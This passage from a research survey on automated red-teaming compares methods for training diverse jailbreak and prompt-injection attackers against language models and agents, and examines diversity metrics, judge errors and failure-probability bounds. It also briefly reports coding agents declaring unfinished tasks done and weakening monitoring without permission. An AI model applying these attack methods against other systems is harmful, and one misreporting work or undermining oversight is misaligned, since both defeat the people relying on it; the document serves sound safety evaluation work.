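The method also maximises novelty rather than the judge's score, which only has to satisfy a constraint, for example that its average stays at or above 0.7. The algorithm multiplies the score by a weight that rises while the average is too low and falls once it is high enough, so the weight grows no larger than it has to. A similar constraint keeps the prompts readable. Because the constraint on the score applies to the average, a higher score still adds more to the reward at any given weight. Zhao and colleagues' description of the method as treating failures with different scores equally is therefore not quite right.

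In the main experiment, the attacker and the tested model were both versions of GPT-2. The table compares methods at similar success rates. Higher numbers mean more variety, and the last column is an index of how many distinct meanings the successful attacks contain.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of wording | Average distance in meaning | Index of distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
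| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, average score 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity-driven, lower weight on success | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, average score 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a novelty reward at all. The repair for stagnation, which compares each prompt with only the nearest 16 in the history, makes little detectable difference on these measures. When DiveR-CT used the whole history instead, the average distance was 0.41 rather than 0.39 and the index was 0.117 rather than 0.123. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

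The adjustable weight mattered more against stronger models. With its usual settings, the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate fell sharply against Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while DiveR-CT's attacker succeeded more often and still wrote more varied attacks. When successes are rare, a fixed novelty bonus can outweigh the reward for them. *CDE* (2025), which concerns reinforcement learning for language models in general, instead caps the bonus in proportion to the main reward, so an output with a reward of 0 would earn no bonus.

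DiveR-CT also showed one sign of reaching a new failure mode. With Llama Guard 2 as the judge, it found cybersecurity attacks that neither baseline found.

Neither method makes the target distribution broad at any one time. In the DiveR-CT experiments, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus each had a weight of 0.001, while each novelty term had a weight of 1. With these weights, the formula for the optimum implies that a difference of 0.01 in novelty changes a prompt's probability by a factor of about 150. The distribution therefore has a very sharp peak, and variety has to come from that peak moving over time.

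### Choosing the goals first

Beutel and colleagues give the attacker its goals instead of letting it choose which failure modes to pursue. A language model either writes the goals, 200 at a time from a couple of examples, or extracts them from prompts that human red-teamers wrote earlier. Each goal comes with its own yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether a reply urges the user to exercise daily. They then train the attacker to produce attacks for every goal in the list.

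To vary the attacks on a single goal, they let the attacker make five attempts in a row, with its earlier attempts and their results in view. From the second attempt on, the reward includes a term for style:

1 − similarity to the closest earlier attempt

Before measuring similarity, they remove the embedding directions that encode the goals, so the remaining directions reflect style and tactics. They multiply the resulting variety term by the success score, so an attacker gets little reward for variety alone.

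This reward depends on past outputs but still has a fixed optimum. The history covers only one short sequence and is part of the attacker's input, so training can target a single distribution over whole sequences of attempts. A curiosity-driven attacker does not get its history as input, and the reward for the same prompt falls as training goes on.

The team trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives results for jailbreaks, averaged over ten attempts per goal.

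| Attacker | Success rate | Average distance | Average distance in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success reward only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals, several attempts, style term | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The curiosity-driven attacker does much worse here than its inventors' results suggest, but this test covers only the trained attacker, not everything it wrote during training. Its success rate also had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across three runs.

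The goals worked less well than the table suggests. Judged by each goal's question, the single-attempt attacker succeeded only 15% of the time, and the multiple-attempt attackers 3%. The attackers mostly ignored the assigned goal and wrote something that a general moderation classifier would flag. The reward encouraged this because it averaged the classifier's score and the answer to the goal's question. An attacker that always triggers the classifier but never meets the goal gets a reward of 0.5. An attacker that pursues the goal, and gets full marks on both measures when it succeeds, has to succeed more than half the time to do better.

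In prompt injection, the goal's question was the only measure of success, so the attacker could not take this shortcut. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, and its average distance was nearly as high as the untrained attacker's (0.20 against 0.23). A list of goals therefore protects coverage only if the reward depends on meeting them.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to goals that were not in the attacker's training. A large language model turns each goal into specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a set of questions for the judge. Combining these gave 36,220 training instructions for an attacker with 8 billion parameters. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the training goals and from 21% to 29% on new ones.

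Training did not make the successful attacks more varied. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. Padmakumar and colleagues read the attacks and found that these usually followed the example and the disguise given in the instruction, so much of the variety came from the instructions.

They then added a diversity term, with mixed results. In one set-up, the attacker did slightly worse on the training goals but better on new ones, and its attacks were more varied than even the untrained model's. In another, which used the settings that had worked best without the term, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. They could not explain the collapse but suggested that more tuning might prevent it. Even when the term raised measured diversity, they saw no new features in the attacks they inspected.

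The design of the term may explain that last observation. It compared each attack with a fixed set of attacks from the untrained model, so its basis for comparison did not change during training, as a curiosity reward's does. But it rewarded attacks for differing from the untrained model's, whether or not they resembled one another. An attacker that repeated a single unusual prompt would have earned the full bonus.

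### How attackers game a diversity reward

An attacker can earn a diversity bonus by repeating an outlier, without finding new attack families. Beutel and colleagues found an easier way, in which the attacker padded its prompts with arbitrary text. The padding changed the embeddings but not the attacks, so they added a length penalty. They also noticed that the curiosity-driven attacker's prompts scored as fairly diverse but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye".

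An attacker can also earn a novelty reward by changing the harmful request. Song and colleagues measured the similarity of attack prompts that shared a request, a strategy or both. With one pair of strategy list and embedding model, prompts that shared both had an average similarity of 0.72. Switching to another strategy lowered it by 0.07, while switching to another request lowered it by 0.37. An attacker free to choose its request would gain about five times as much novelty from a new request as from a new strategy. In their other three comparisons, the ratio was between 2.3 and 3.2.

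Their own method, CoFiBreak, fixes the request and rewards strategies directly. A language model labels every turn of each attack with strategies from a fixed list. Among the attacks that pass a threshold for effectiveness, a strategy then earns roughly

−log(its share of the strategies in the group)

Averaged over the group, this is the entropy of the mix of strategies. The attacker therefore gets an entropy bonus over strategies instead of the usual one over wordings, so having many possible wordings doesn't increase a strategy's bonus.

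Song and colleagues recognise that an attacker could satisfy this reward too by naming a different strategy each time while keeping the same persona and output format. They add a second bonus for distance between embeddings, after removing information about the request from the embeddings.

CoFiBreak's successful attacks covered 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as the strongest baseline's, as counted with a different and more detailed list than the one used in training. Using a different list makes it less likely that the attacker scored well only by learning to exploit the labelling model. The strategies also worked on models not used in training. Against Claude Opus 4.6, at least one of ten attacks succeeded for 71% of AdvBench requests.

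### Rainbow Teaming

Quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary methods, does without a diversity bonus. It divides the possible solutions into cells and keeps the best one found for each. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, apply it to attacks with a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. One cell might hold the best attack that uses role play to get help with planning a crime. Each iteration works as follows:

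1. The algorithm picks a prompt from the grid and a cell to improve, favouring cells with weak attacks.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the cell's risk category and then its attack style.
3. If the new prompt is worded too much like the old one, the algorithm discards it.
4. The tested model answers, and a judge compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew.
5. The cell keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful answer.

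This method doesn't train an attacker, so there is no divergence to choose. Prompts compete only with others in the same cell, so if A, B and C each had a cell, each would get one place, whatever probabilities the reference model assigned them. The search also reuses prompts from other cells, and it found fewer working attacks when it started each prompt from scratch. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the hundred prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B.

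The cells can still fill up with the same attack. Without step 3, the success rate rose to 99%, but overlap in wording nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search reused highly effective prompts across several cells. The algorithm also chooses the cell before it writes the prompt and does not check that the prompt belongs there. A full grid of a hundred cells may therefore contain fewer than a hundred different attacks.

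A single good prompt per cell does not cover every failure in that cell either. Samvelyan and colleagues retrained Llama 2-chat 7B on the prompts from twelve grids, and its failure rate on three other grids fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new grid's prompts caused failures. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every good prompt it finds for a cell, though it still relies on a predefined grid.

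Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest discovering categories automatically. An attack style left off the grid has no cell of its own, so the search can find it only by chance while filling another cell.

### Compared with a change of divergence

Novelty rewards change the target distribution, but the attacker still minimises reverse KL on its own samples. The attacker in the earlier example writes family B only 0.075% of the time, although the target distribution gives it 9%. With β at 0.1, a novelty bonus of weight 1 that recognises families would roughly triple the push towards B, while forward KL would multiply it by about 24. The bonus is therefore a poor substitute for forward KL if the target distribution already includes B and the attacker has merely stopped writing it.

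A novelty bonus is a better substitute for changing the divergence when B has almost no share of the target distribution, because a different divergence would not help and the bonus can raise B's share. The bonus needs a measure of novelty that separates B from A. Strategy labels can do this if they include one for B. Word overlap and raw embeddings mostly detect new phrasing and new topics, so the attacker can earn the bonus by rewording A or changing its topic.

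Both the bonus and a forward-KL estimate from the attacker's own prompts also depend on B appearing in a batch. Goals and grids avoid this problem because the developer can ask for B by name. For a known category, that may help more than any change of divergence. The attacker would still have to find any unnamed family through its own exploration.

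## How is the diversity of attacks measured, and when do the measures mislead?

Like a novelty bonus, a diversity score that compares finished attackers is useful only if it distinguishes one attack family from another. Few researchers report such scores. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 66 gave an attack success rate and only 11 evaluated the diversity of the attacks.

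Different measures of diversity can give very different results for the same attacks. Suppose one attacker divides its successes equally between two families whose embeddings are 0.9 apart, and another divides its successes equally among ten families, each 0.5 from every other. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all prompts in a family have the same embedding.

| Measure | Two families, 0.9 apart | Ten families, 0.5 apart |
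|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Groups, joining prompts less than 0.4 apart | 2 | 10 |
| Groups, joining prompts less than 0.6 apart | 2 | 1 |
| Gini-Simpson index | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Normalised entropy, out of ten known families | 0.30 | 1 |
| Normalised entropy, out of the families found | 1 | 1 |

### Wording and meaning

Word overlap is usually measured with self-BLEU. BLEU comes from machine translation and rises with the share of a text's short word sequences that also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each prompt with all the others as references, and the diversity score is

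1 − average of BLEU(prompt, all other prompts)

*PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses this as its main diversity score, to match earlier work on automated red-teaming, and notes that a higher score indicates fewer repeated words. "What's your phone number?" and "How can I ring you?" have no words in common, so they look diverse even though both ask directly for the same thing. Two prompts that disguise the same long request in different ways can look alike because both repeat the request. The score also tends to fall as a collection grows, because each prompt has more others it can overlap with.

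Embeddings are meant to capture meaning instead. The usual score averages over all pairs of successful prompts:

Mean distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity of prompts i and j)

Tava's diversity retention is based on this mean distance. In the example, half of the first attacker's pairs combine different families, at a distance of 0.9, so the mean is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. For the second attacker, nine in ten pairs combine different families, at a distance of 0.5, so the mean is also 0.45. An attacker can therefore raise its mean distance by making two families less alike, without finding a third.

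The Vendi score does distinguish the two attackers. It starts from the table of cosine similarities between all n prompts, divided by n, and takes the eigenvalues λ of that table:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ·log λ)

The result is an effective number of distinct prompts, which ranges from 1, when all n prompts are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. The ten families score only 5.3 because they partly resemble one another.

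Both scores depend on what the embedding represents. Song and colleagues found that changing the harmful request moved a prompt's embedding much further than changing the strategy. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) therefore replaces the request and any names or addresses with placeholders before measuring distance. It still uses embedding distance only as a secondary check, because surface edits can inflate it.

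### Counting groups

A cluster count is the number of groups formed by joining prompts that are closer than some threshold. In the example, the attacker with ten families looks five times as varied as the other at a threshold of 0.4, and half as varied at 0.6. If prompts within a family were 0.1 apart instead of identical, every prompt would be its own group at a threshold of 0.05.

The count also grows with the number of successes. If each success is equally likely to fall in any of 50 families, 20 successes will cover 16.6 families on average and 200 will cover 49.1. In the comparison by Kwon and colleagues, Stable-GFlowNet had 134 distinct attacks from about 950 successes, and Jailbreak-R1 had 75 from about 75. With only 75 successes, Stable-GFlowNet could have had at most 75 distinct attacks, the same number as Jailbreak-R1.

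The same problem arises without embeddings if researchers define their units too finely. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) counts every distinct sequence of attack phases as a strategy, so GPT-4o-mini used 98 strategies in 100 runs, and 56 in its 56 successful runs. A count this close to its maximum is weak evidence of how many kinds of attack the model can produce.

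### Categories and their shares

Researchers can avoid thresholds on distance by sorting successes into a fixed list of categories. The simplest score is the share of categories with at least one success. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it with a detector that scores each prompt and response in every category:

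Coverage = share of categories j in which the highest score exceeds the threshold τ_j

Because one prompt is enough to fill a category, a false alarm can fill it too. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of prompts in a category, 300 harmless results will fill it 95% of the time.

Two other scores use p_i, the share of successes in category i:

Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ p_i²

Normalised entropy = −Σ p_i·log p_i / log K

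The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two successful attacks drawn at random belong to different categories. For a small collection, 1 − Σ n_i(n_i − 1)/[N(N − 1)] removes the bias from pairing a success with itself, where n_i is the number of successes in category i and N is the total. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the successes are spread across K categories. If K counts only the categories the attacker found, an attacker whose successes are split evenly between two categories gets the same score as one whose successes are split evenly among ten.

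*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra et al., 2026) reports both indices because entropy responds more to rare categories and Gini-Simpson to common ones. It says that normalised entropy heavily penalises leaving out a rare category, but the penalty can be small. Suppose nine families share 99% of the successes equally and a tenth family has the other 1%. If the attacker drops the tenth family, the Gini-Simpson index falls from 0.891 to 0.889 and the normalised entropy from 0.969 to 0.954. If K is also reduced to the nine families still found, the normalised entropy rises to 1. Like reverse KL, these indices penalise the loss of a rare family very little.

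Many attacks combine several techniques, so a single category per attack can be too crude. The Jaccard distance compares two sets of techniques:

1 − (techniques in both sets) / (techniques in either set)

If one attack combines a false claim of authority with urgency, and another combines the same claim with fiction, they share one of three techniques, so their distance is 0.67. An attacker's score is the average distance between pairs of its successful attacks. Attacks that use fewer techniques tend to overlap less, which raises the score.

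### Methods and consequences

Attack families and failure modes need separate lists of categories. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses nine kinds of risk and twelve attack strategies, which make 108 pairings. Twelve attacks could include every risk and every strategy but cover only 12 of these pairings. The system counts the attacks collected for each pairing and favours pairings with few attacks, because the researchers found that an unguided generator concentrates on a few familiar ones.

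ASPIRE is a system for finding prompt injections against AI agents. He et al. classify each successful attack by its consequence (such as an unauthorised payment), its injection method and the source that carried the injection (such as an email or calendar entry), and count each distinct combination as one vulnerability. With Gemini-3.7-Flash writing the attacks, ASPIRE found 96 vulnerabilities, spanning 43 consequences and six methods.

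When the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite wrote the attacks, the mix of methods stayed about as even, with a normalised entropy of 0.768 compared with 0.775. The mix of harmful consequences became less even, and its entropy fell from 0.903 to 0.593.

These indices cannot describe all 43 consequences pooled together. With 43 categories, a Gini-Simpson index of 0.736 allows a normalised entropy of at most about 0.67, well below the reported 0.903. He et al. presumably used broader categories or averaged over smaller environments.

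When half of the system was disabled, the version with the higher success rate had narrower coverage. A version that only refined promising attacks succeeded in 45.5% of tests but found 24 vulnerabilities, while a version that only explored succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. The refining version worked only from candidates listed before testing began, so some of its narrowness came from that restriction.

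The same disagreement appeared in the results for three defences. The table gives success rates on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and lists the remaining vulnerabilities.

| Defence | Success, AgentDojo | Success, AgentDyn | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |

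PI-Guard reduced the success rate most, but MELON removed more vulnerabilities. All six methods still worked against every defence.

The counts rely on the labels that ASPIRE gave each test when designing it, so two labels for nearly the same harm could count as two different harms. Its instructions forbid synonyms, which reduces the risk. The results also don't show whether ASPIRE is more varied than other attackers, because the ones He and colleagues ran succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests, too few to compare.

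### When one taxonomy generates and scores the attacks

Coverage can be high simply because the attacker worked through the same list of categories that the researchers later used to score it. Wei and colleagues generate starting prompts for each of six threat categories, require the search to cover all six, and then report full coverage. They found a weakness in the tested model in every category, but this result provides little information about weaknesses outside the six.

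Damianakis and Psounis face the same problem and test for it. Their attacker, AutoPI, uses a taxonomy of prompt injections with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. A language model writes an injection for each sub-technique and then reworks those that fail. They compared AutoPI with three other attackers by testing Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. PIMiner draws on a library of strategies, AutoDojo has a language model refine its attacks, and they describe Climbing the Hill as trained by reinforcement learning.

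Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful injection from its text alone, so that the scores didn't depend on which technique AutoPI had tried to use. A technique counted if at least two calls identified it. This matters because only 73% of the successes from AutoPI's sweep contained the sub-technique it had tried to use.

| Attacker | Techniques, all successes | Techniques, 98 successes | Mean Jaccard distance | Mean embedding distance |
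|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI | 31 | 22.9 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 16.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The second column of numbers gives averages over random sets of 98 successes from each attacker. On this measure, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. PIMiner had more successes than AutoPI, so AutoPI's original lead did not come from having a larger sample. Its extra techniques must mostly be rare ones that a sample of 98 tends to miss.

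With still fewer successes, the order reverses. In sets of eight successes, PIMiner shows 14.3 techniques and AutoPI 10.1, and AutoPI leads only from about 60 successes. PIMiner combines several techniques in each injection, so a few of its attacks cover many techniques. On a second benchmark, IPI Arena, no attacker had more than 13 labelled successes, and PIMiner again showed more techniques in sets of eight, 16.9 to 8.8. Which attacker ranks as more diverse can therefore depend on the sample size.

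Small samples also make percentage differences look large. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI covered 25% to 400% more classes than the other attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5. AutoPI covered five classes and the others covered four, two and one, with only four to six successes per attacker.

Equal sample sizes don't remove the circularity, because a technique missing from the taxonomy isn't counted for any method. Embedding distance doesn't use the taxonomy, but it gave mixed results. AutoPI and PIMiner scored almost the same with one encoder, and PIMiner scored higher with another. On the scenarios that AutoPI's fixed opening attack had failed to break, AutoPI scored higher with both encoders. A stronger test would count techniques using an independently written taxonomy, but Damianakis and Psounis leave that test for later work.

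A comparison of Climbing the Hill and AutoPI supports the suspicion that an attacker can have a high success rate while using a narrow range of attacks. With equal compute, Climbing the Hill succeeded in 84.1% of the AgentDojo scenarios and AutoPI in 42.9%, but over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks included a claim of authority. Because the attackers differ in many ways besides their training, we can't attribute this uniformity to reinforcement learning or to reverse KL from this comparison.

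### Diversity and success across many attacks

*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) brings 37 published attack methods into one framework. For each method, it measures the mean embedding distance between the prompts that succeeded against GPT-5.2.

| Method | Success rate | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 99.0% | 0.820 |
| Mousetrap | 97.5% | 0.174 |
| X-Teaming | 75.5% | 0.795 |
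| JOOD | 65.0% | below 0.001 |
| PAIR | 38.5% | 0.787 |
| SeqAR | 25.0% | 0.087 |
| CipherChat | 14.5% | 0.055 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.5% | below 0.001 |

Neither success nor diversity guarantees the other. EvoSynth and Mousetrap succeeded about equally often, but one had nearly five times the other's mean distance. TreeAttack had high diversity but succeeded only 11.0% of the time.

Rainbow Teaming's near-zero diversity score is surprising, because Samvelyan and colleagues designed the method to fill a grid with different attacks, but the score may just be a default value in the code. Every success rate in the comparison is a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be with 200 requests, so Rainbow Teaming's 0.5% probably means one success. Mean distance is undefined for a single prompt because there are no pairs to average, so the score is not evidence that the method's attacks are all alike.

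JOOD and another near-zero method, CS-DJ, attack through images. If the embeddings represent only the accompanying text, they miss whatever variety the images contain.

The high scores may also be misleading, because the formula compares successful prompts across the many different requests each method attacked. A method that inserts each request openly into the same template could score well, while one that encodes the requests, as CipherChat does, could make different requests look similar. Comparing only attacks on the same request, as Tava did, avoids this problem.

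### Judge errors that look like new families

All these measures assume that the successes are real. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming run that reported many jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper uses Bayes' rule to explain how this can happen. If a share π of attempts truly succeed, and the judge fires on a share η of real successes and a share φ of failures, then

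share of reported successes that are real = πη / [πη + (1 − π)φ]

For the simple pattern-matching judges in many red-teaming tools, the paper puts η at roughly 0.9 and φ at roughly 0.3. If 5% of attempts succeed, only 14% of the reported successes are real.

Language models can also be poor judges of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that adversarial prompts can draw distorted, improbable text from a model, unlike the harmful answers that judges are trained to recognise. People read 6,642 responses that one judge had scored as harmful and agreed with it on 1,437 of them (22%). (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but its remark that higher harmfulness ratings are rarer agrees with the counts.) The 22% share is not typical of every red-teaming run, because one of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many chances to make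 a mistake.

A few false successes can distort a diversity score far more than they distort the success rate. Suppose an attacker writes 900 working prompts from one family and 100 pieces of gibberish, and the judge wrongly accepts five of the 100. The success rate rises from 90.0% to 90.5%. If the five have nothing in common, the number of groups rises from one to six. Mean distance is much less sensitive, rising only from 0 to 0.01 even if each of the five is 0.9 from every other accepted prompt.

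A judge can also hide a failure mode. Wan and colleagues gave eight automatic judges the same 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The study's first author read the responses and counted 26 successes, or 5.0%. The strictest judge, a classifier from the HarmBench project, missed 16 of these, 14 of which were misinformation such as fake news. A diversity score based on that judge would miss most of this failure mode even if the attacker had found it. The judge with the highest rate, OpenAI's moderation classifier, counted as successes 34 responses that the human reader rejected. A simple word-matching check classed 32 of these as refusals, and most were replies to requests about bombs or weapons.

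*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying a success rate by the share of reported successes that are real. That correction doesn't work for a count of attack families, because it doesn't show which families are false.

### A worked audit

A developer can use the following procedure to guard against most of these errors when comparing two attackers, X and Y. In this example, each attacker has written 2,000 prompts for the same requests to the same tested model.

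1. Remove copies. Replace the requests and names with placeholders and merge prompts whose remaining text is the same, keeping a record of how often each one occurred.
2. Verify the successes. Run a second judge with a different definition of harm, and have people read a random sample of the results. They should also read every success in a family with only a few members, since one mistake there can create the whole family.
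3. Fix the sample size. If N successes include n_i from family i, a random k of them contain on average Σ [1 − C(N − n_i, k)/C(N, k)] families, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.
4. Count on two taxonomies, one of attack families and one of failure modes. Neither should have guided the training or prompting of either attacker, and whoever assigns the labels should not know which attacker wrote the prompt.
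5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and apply the first four steps to each run.
6. Report an interval for the difference between the attackers, along with the judge's instructions, its threshold for success and any distance thresholds.

Suppose the first run of each attacker gives these results.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Successes according to the judge | 1,800 | 200 |
| After removing copies | 600 | 150 |
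| After verification | 540 | 60 |
| Attack families, all verified successes | 21 | 15 |
| Attack families, 60 verified successes | 7.0 | 15 |
| Failure modes, 60 verified successes | 2 | 6 |

Here X has 480 successes in one family and three in each of twenty others, while Y has four in each of fifteen families. Without verification, Y's 90 false successes could have added as many as 90 spurious families.

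At equal sample size, Y is about twice as varied. But across all 2,000 prompts from each attacker, X found more attack families, though most of them would be easy to overlook among its 480 similar successes. Both comparisons belong in the report, because the first measures variety at equal sample size and the second measures how many families each attacker finds in 2,000 prompts. Neither includes families that both attackers missed, which need a separate estimate.

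One run of each method is not enough to establish a difference. Suppose five runs of X contain 7, 9, 6, 12 and 8 families per 60 successes, and five runs of Y contain 15, 11, 14, 9 and 16. The averages are 8.4 and 13.0, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 to 8.5 families. Y probably finds more families, but the difference could be tiny. Resampling the prompts from a single run of each would usually give a much narrower interval, because it would leave out the variation between runs.

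## How much can a red-teaming run say about failures it did not find?

A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know about failures that no attacker found. A red-teaming run can create false confidence if the developer infers from it a failure probability that is too low. A failure probability is defined only relative to a distribution of prompts, so the developer first has to specify one, such as the prompts users are likely to send.

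*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows how much this choice matters. Coding agents severely oversold their work, for example by declaring unfinished tasks done, in 1.8% of sessions in one collection and 0.1% in another. They weakened a monitoring or review process without permission in 1.9% of sessions in the first collection and 0.0% in the second. The 0.0% comes from 3,671 sessions, so it means at most one case. Someone who saw only those sessions would have put the rate below about 0.13% with 95% confidence.

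### Bounds on the failure probability

Write use(x) for the probability that a user sends prompt x, and r(x) for the probability that x causes a failure. The overall failure probability is

F = Σ use(x)·r(x)

Nobody can add this up over all possible prompts, but an attacker q that writes only working prompts provides a lower bound:

log F ≥ log Σ q(x)·[use(x)·r(x)/q(x)] ≥ Σ q(x)·log[use(x)·r(x)/q(x)]

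The first step leaves out the prompts that q never generates. The second step holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

To see how far the bound falls short, let p(x) = use(x)·r(x)/F, which is each prompt's share of all failures. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* describes a method for training attackers to imitate a distribution of this kind. Replacing use(x)·r(x) with F·p(x) gives

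lower bound = log F − KL(q‖p)

The bound falls below log F by the reverse KL. Suppose the attacker matches p perfectly within families that hold a fraction w of all failures, and never writes anything else. Its reverse KL is then −log w, so the bound equals log(w·F) and the developer infers a failure probability of w·F. Since w is at most 1, any error makes the model look safer than it is.

Averaging the same logarithm over p instead of q gives an upper bound:

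upper bound = log F + KL(p‖q)

The excess is now the forward KL. As in training, forward KL requires samples from p, here a representative sample of real failures.

In the three-family example, suppose users write working prompts from A, B and C at the same rates as the reference model, which are 2%, 0.2% and 0.02% of all prompts. The true failure probability is then 2.22%.

| Attacker's split between A, B and C | Lower bound | Upper bound |
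|---|---|---|
| 90.1% / 9.0% / 0.9%, the same as the failures | 2.22% | 2.22% |
| 99% / 0.9% / 0.1% | 2.07% | 2.56% |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 2.00% | none |
| 33.3% each | 0.60% | 4.68% |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 0.02% | none |

The attacker that writes only A gives a better lower bound on how often users will meet a failure than the one that writes all three families equally often, because A accounts for 90% of the failures users meet. The bound is a poor measure of how many families an attacker has found.

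The A-only attacker's success rate becomes misleading once the developer repairs A. It falls from 100% to 0%, while the true failure probability falls from 2.22% to 0.22%. If malicious users then discover B and switch to it, use(x) changes and the failure probability could rise above its original level.

A single prompt that never works also makes the lower bound useless, because its r(x) = 0 sends the average logarithm to minus infinity. Averaging use(x)·r(x)/q(x) without the logarithm avoids this and has the same expected value, w·F, for the attacker that matches p within its families. But this is importance sampling again, so a finite sample usually misses families whose prompts the attacker rarely writes.

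### Propensity bounds

Even for a single prompt, r(x) can be too small to measure by giving the tested model the same prompt repeatedly. If a prompt draws a harmful reply once in a thousand attempts on average, 256 attempts will produce no harmful replies 77% of the time.

A second model that gives such replies readily can help. Let M(y) be the probability that the tested model gives reply y to the prompt, and g(y) the probability that the second model does. If the second model gives only harmful replies, the argument used for F also gives

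log r(x) ≥ average of log[M(y)/g(y)] over replies from g

If every reply is at least a thousandth as likely under the tested model as under the second, r(x) is at least 0.001, even if nobody has seen the tested model fail. This bound can again be too low, because it counts only the kinds of harmful reply that the second model gives.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains attackers with a bound of this type, called the propensity bound, or PRBO. The lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses satisfy a criterion written in ordinary language. According to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the lab uses the bound because rare behaviours almost never earn an attacker any reward, and the bound gives it a smoother signal to follow.

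*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), from Transluce, catalogues over 1,300 patterns of prompts that draw unexpected behaviour from six open-weight models. It estimates each pattern's rate by sampling many more replies, and reports that some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others in nearly all. These rates are values of r(x), so they don't show how often users would send such prompts. The catalogue also doesn't show how many patterns it lacks. Some early finds were not failures, because the search exploited gaps in the judge's instructions. For example, the first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful.

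### Families missing from a sample

An attacker that can write a certain family of prompts may still produce none of them in a particular test. If the family makes up a share s of the attacker's output, n independent prompts contain none from that family with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Several teams that tested GFlowNet attackers drew 1,024 prompts from each.

| Family's share of the output | Chance of missing it in 1,024 prompts | In 10,000 prompts |
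|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 26% | 0.0002% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% |

Perfect training gave family C a share of 0.13% when the rewards were 1, 0.9 and 0.8 and β was 0.1. At that share, about one test in four would miss family C.

Inverting the formula gives an upper limit on the attacker's success rate. If none of n prompts succeeds, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection, which would put the success rate of similar attempts below 0.05%. Willison warns that this offers no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. The limit applies only to attempts drawn from the same distribution, and such an attacker's attempts would come from a different one.

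A red-teaming run can find no failures where another method finds many. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers on twelve pairs of forbidden request and tested model, using requests on which thousands of prompts from an attacker without reinforcement learning had all failed. Ordinary reinforcement learning found no successful prompts in eleven of the twelve pairs. The paper's method, which starts with a version of the tested model that rarely refuses and gradually restores the refusals, found some in all twelve. In one pair, none of 768 prompts from the ordinarily trained attackers succeeded, which puts an upper limit of 0.4% on their success rate, while attackers trained with the new method succeeded 61% of the time.

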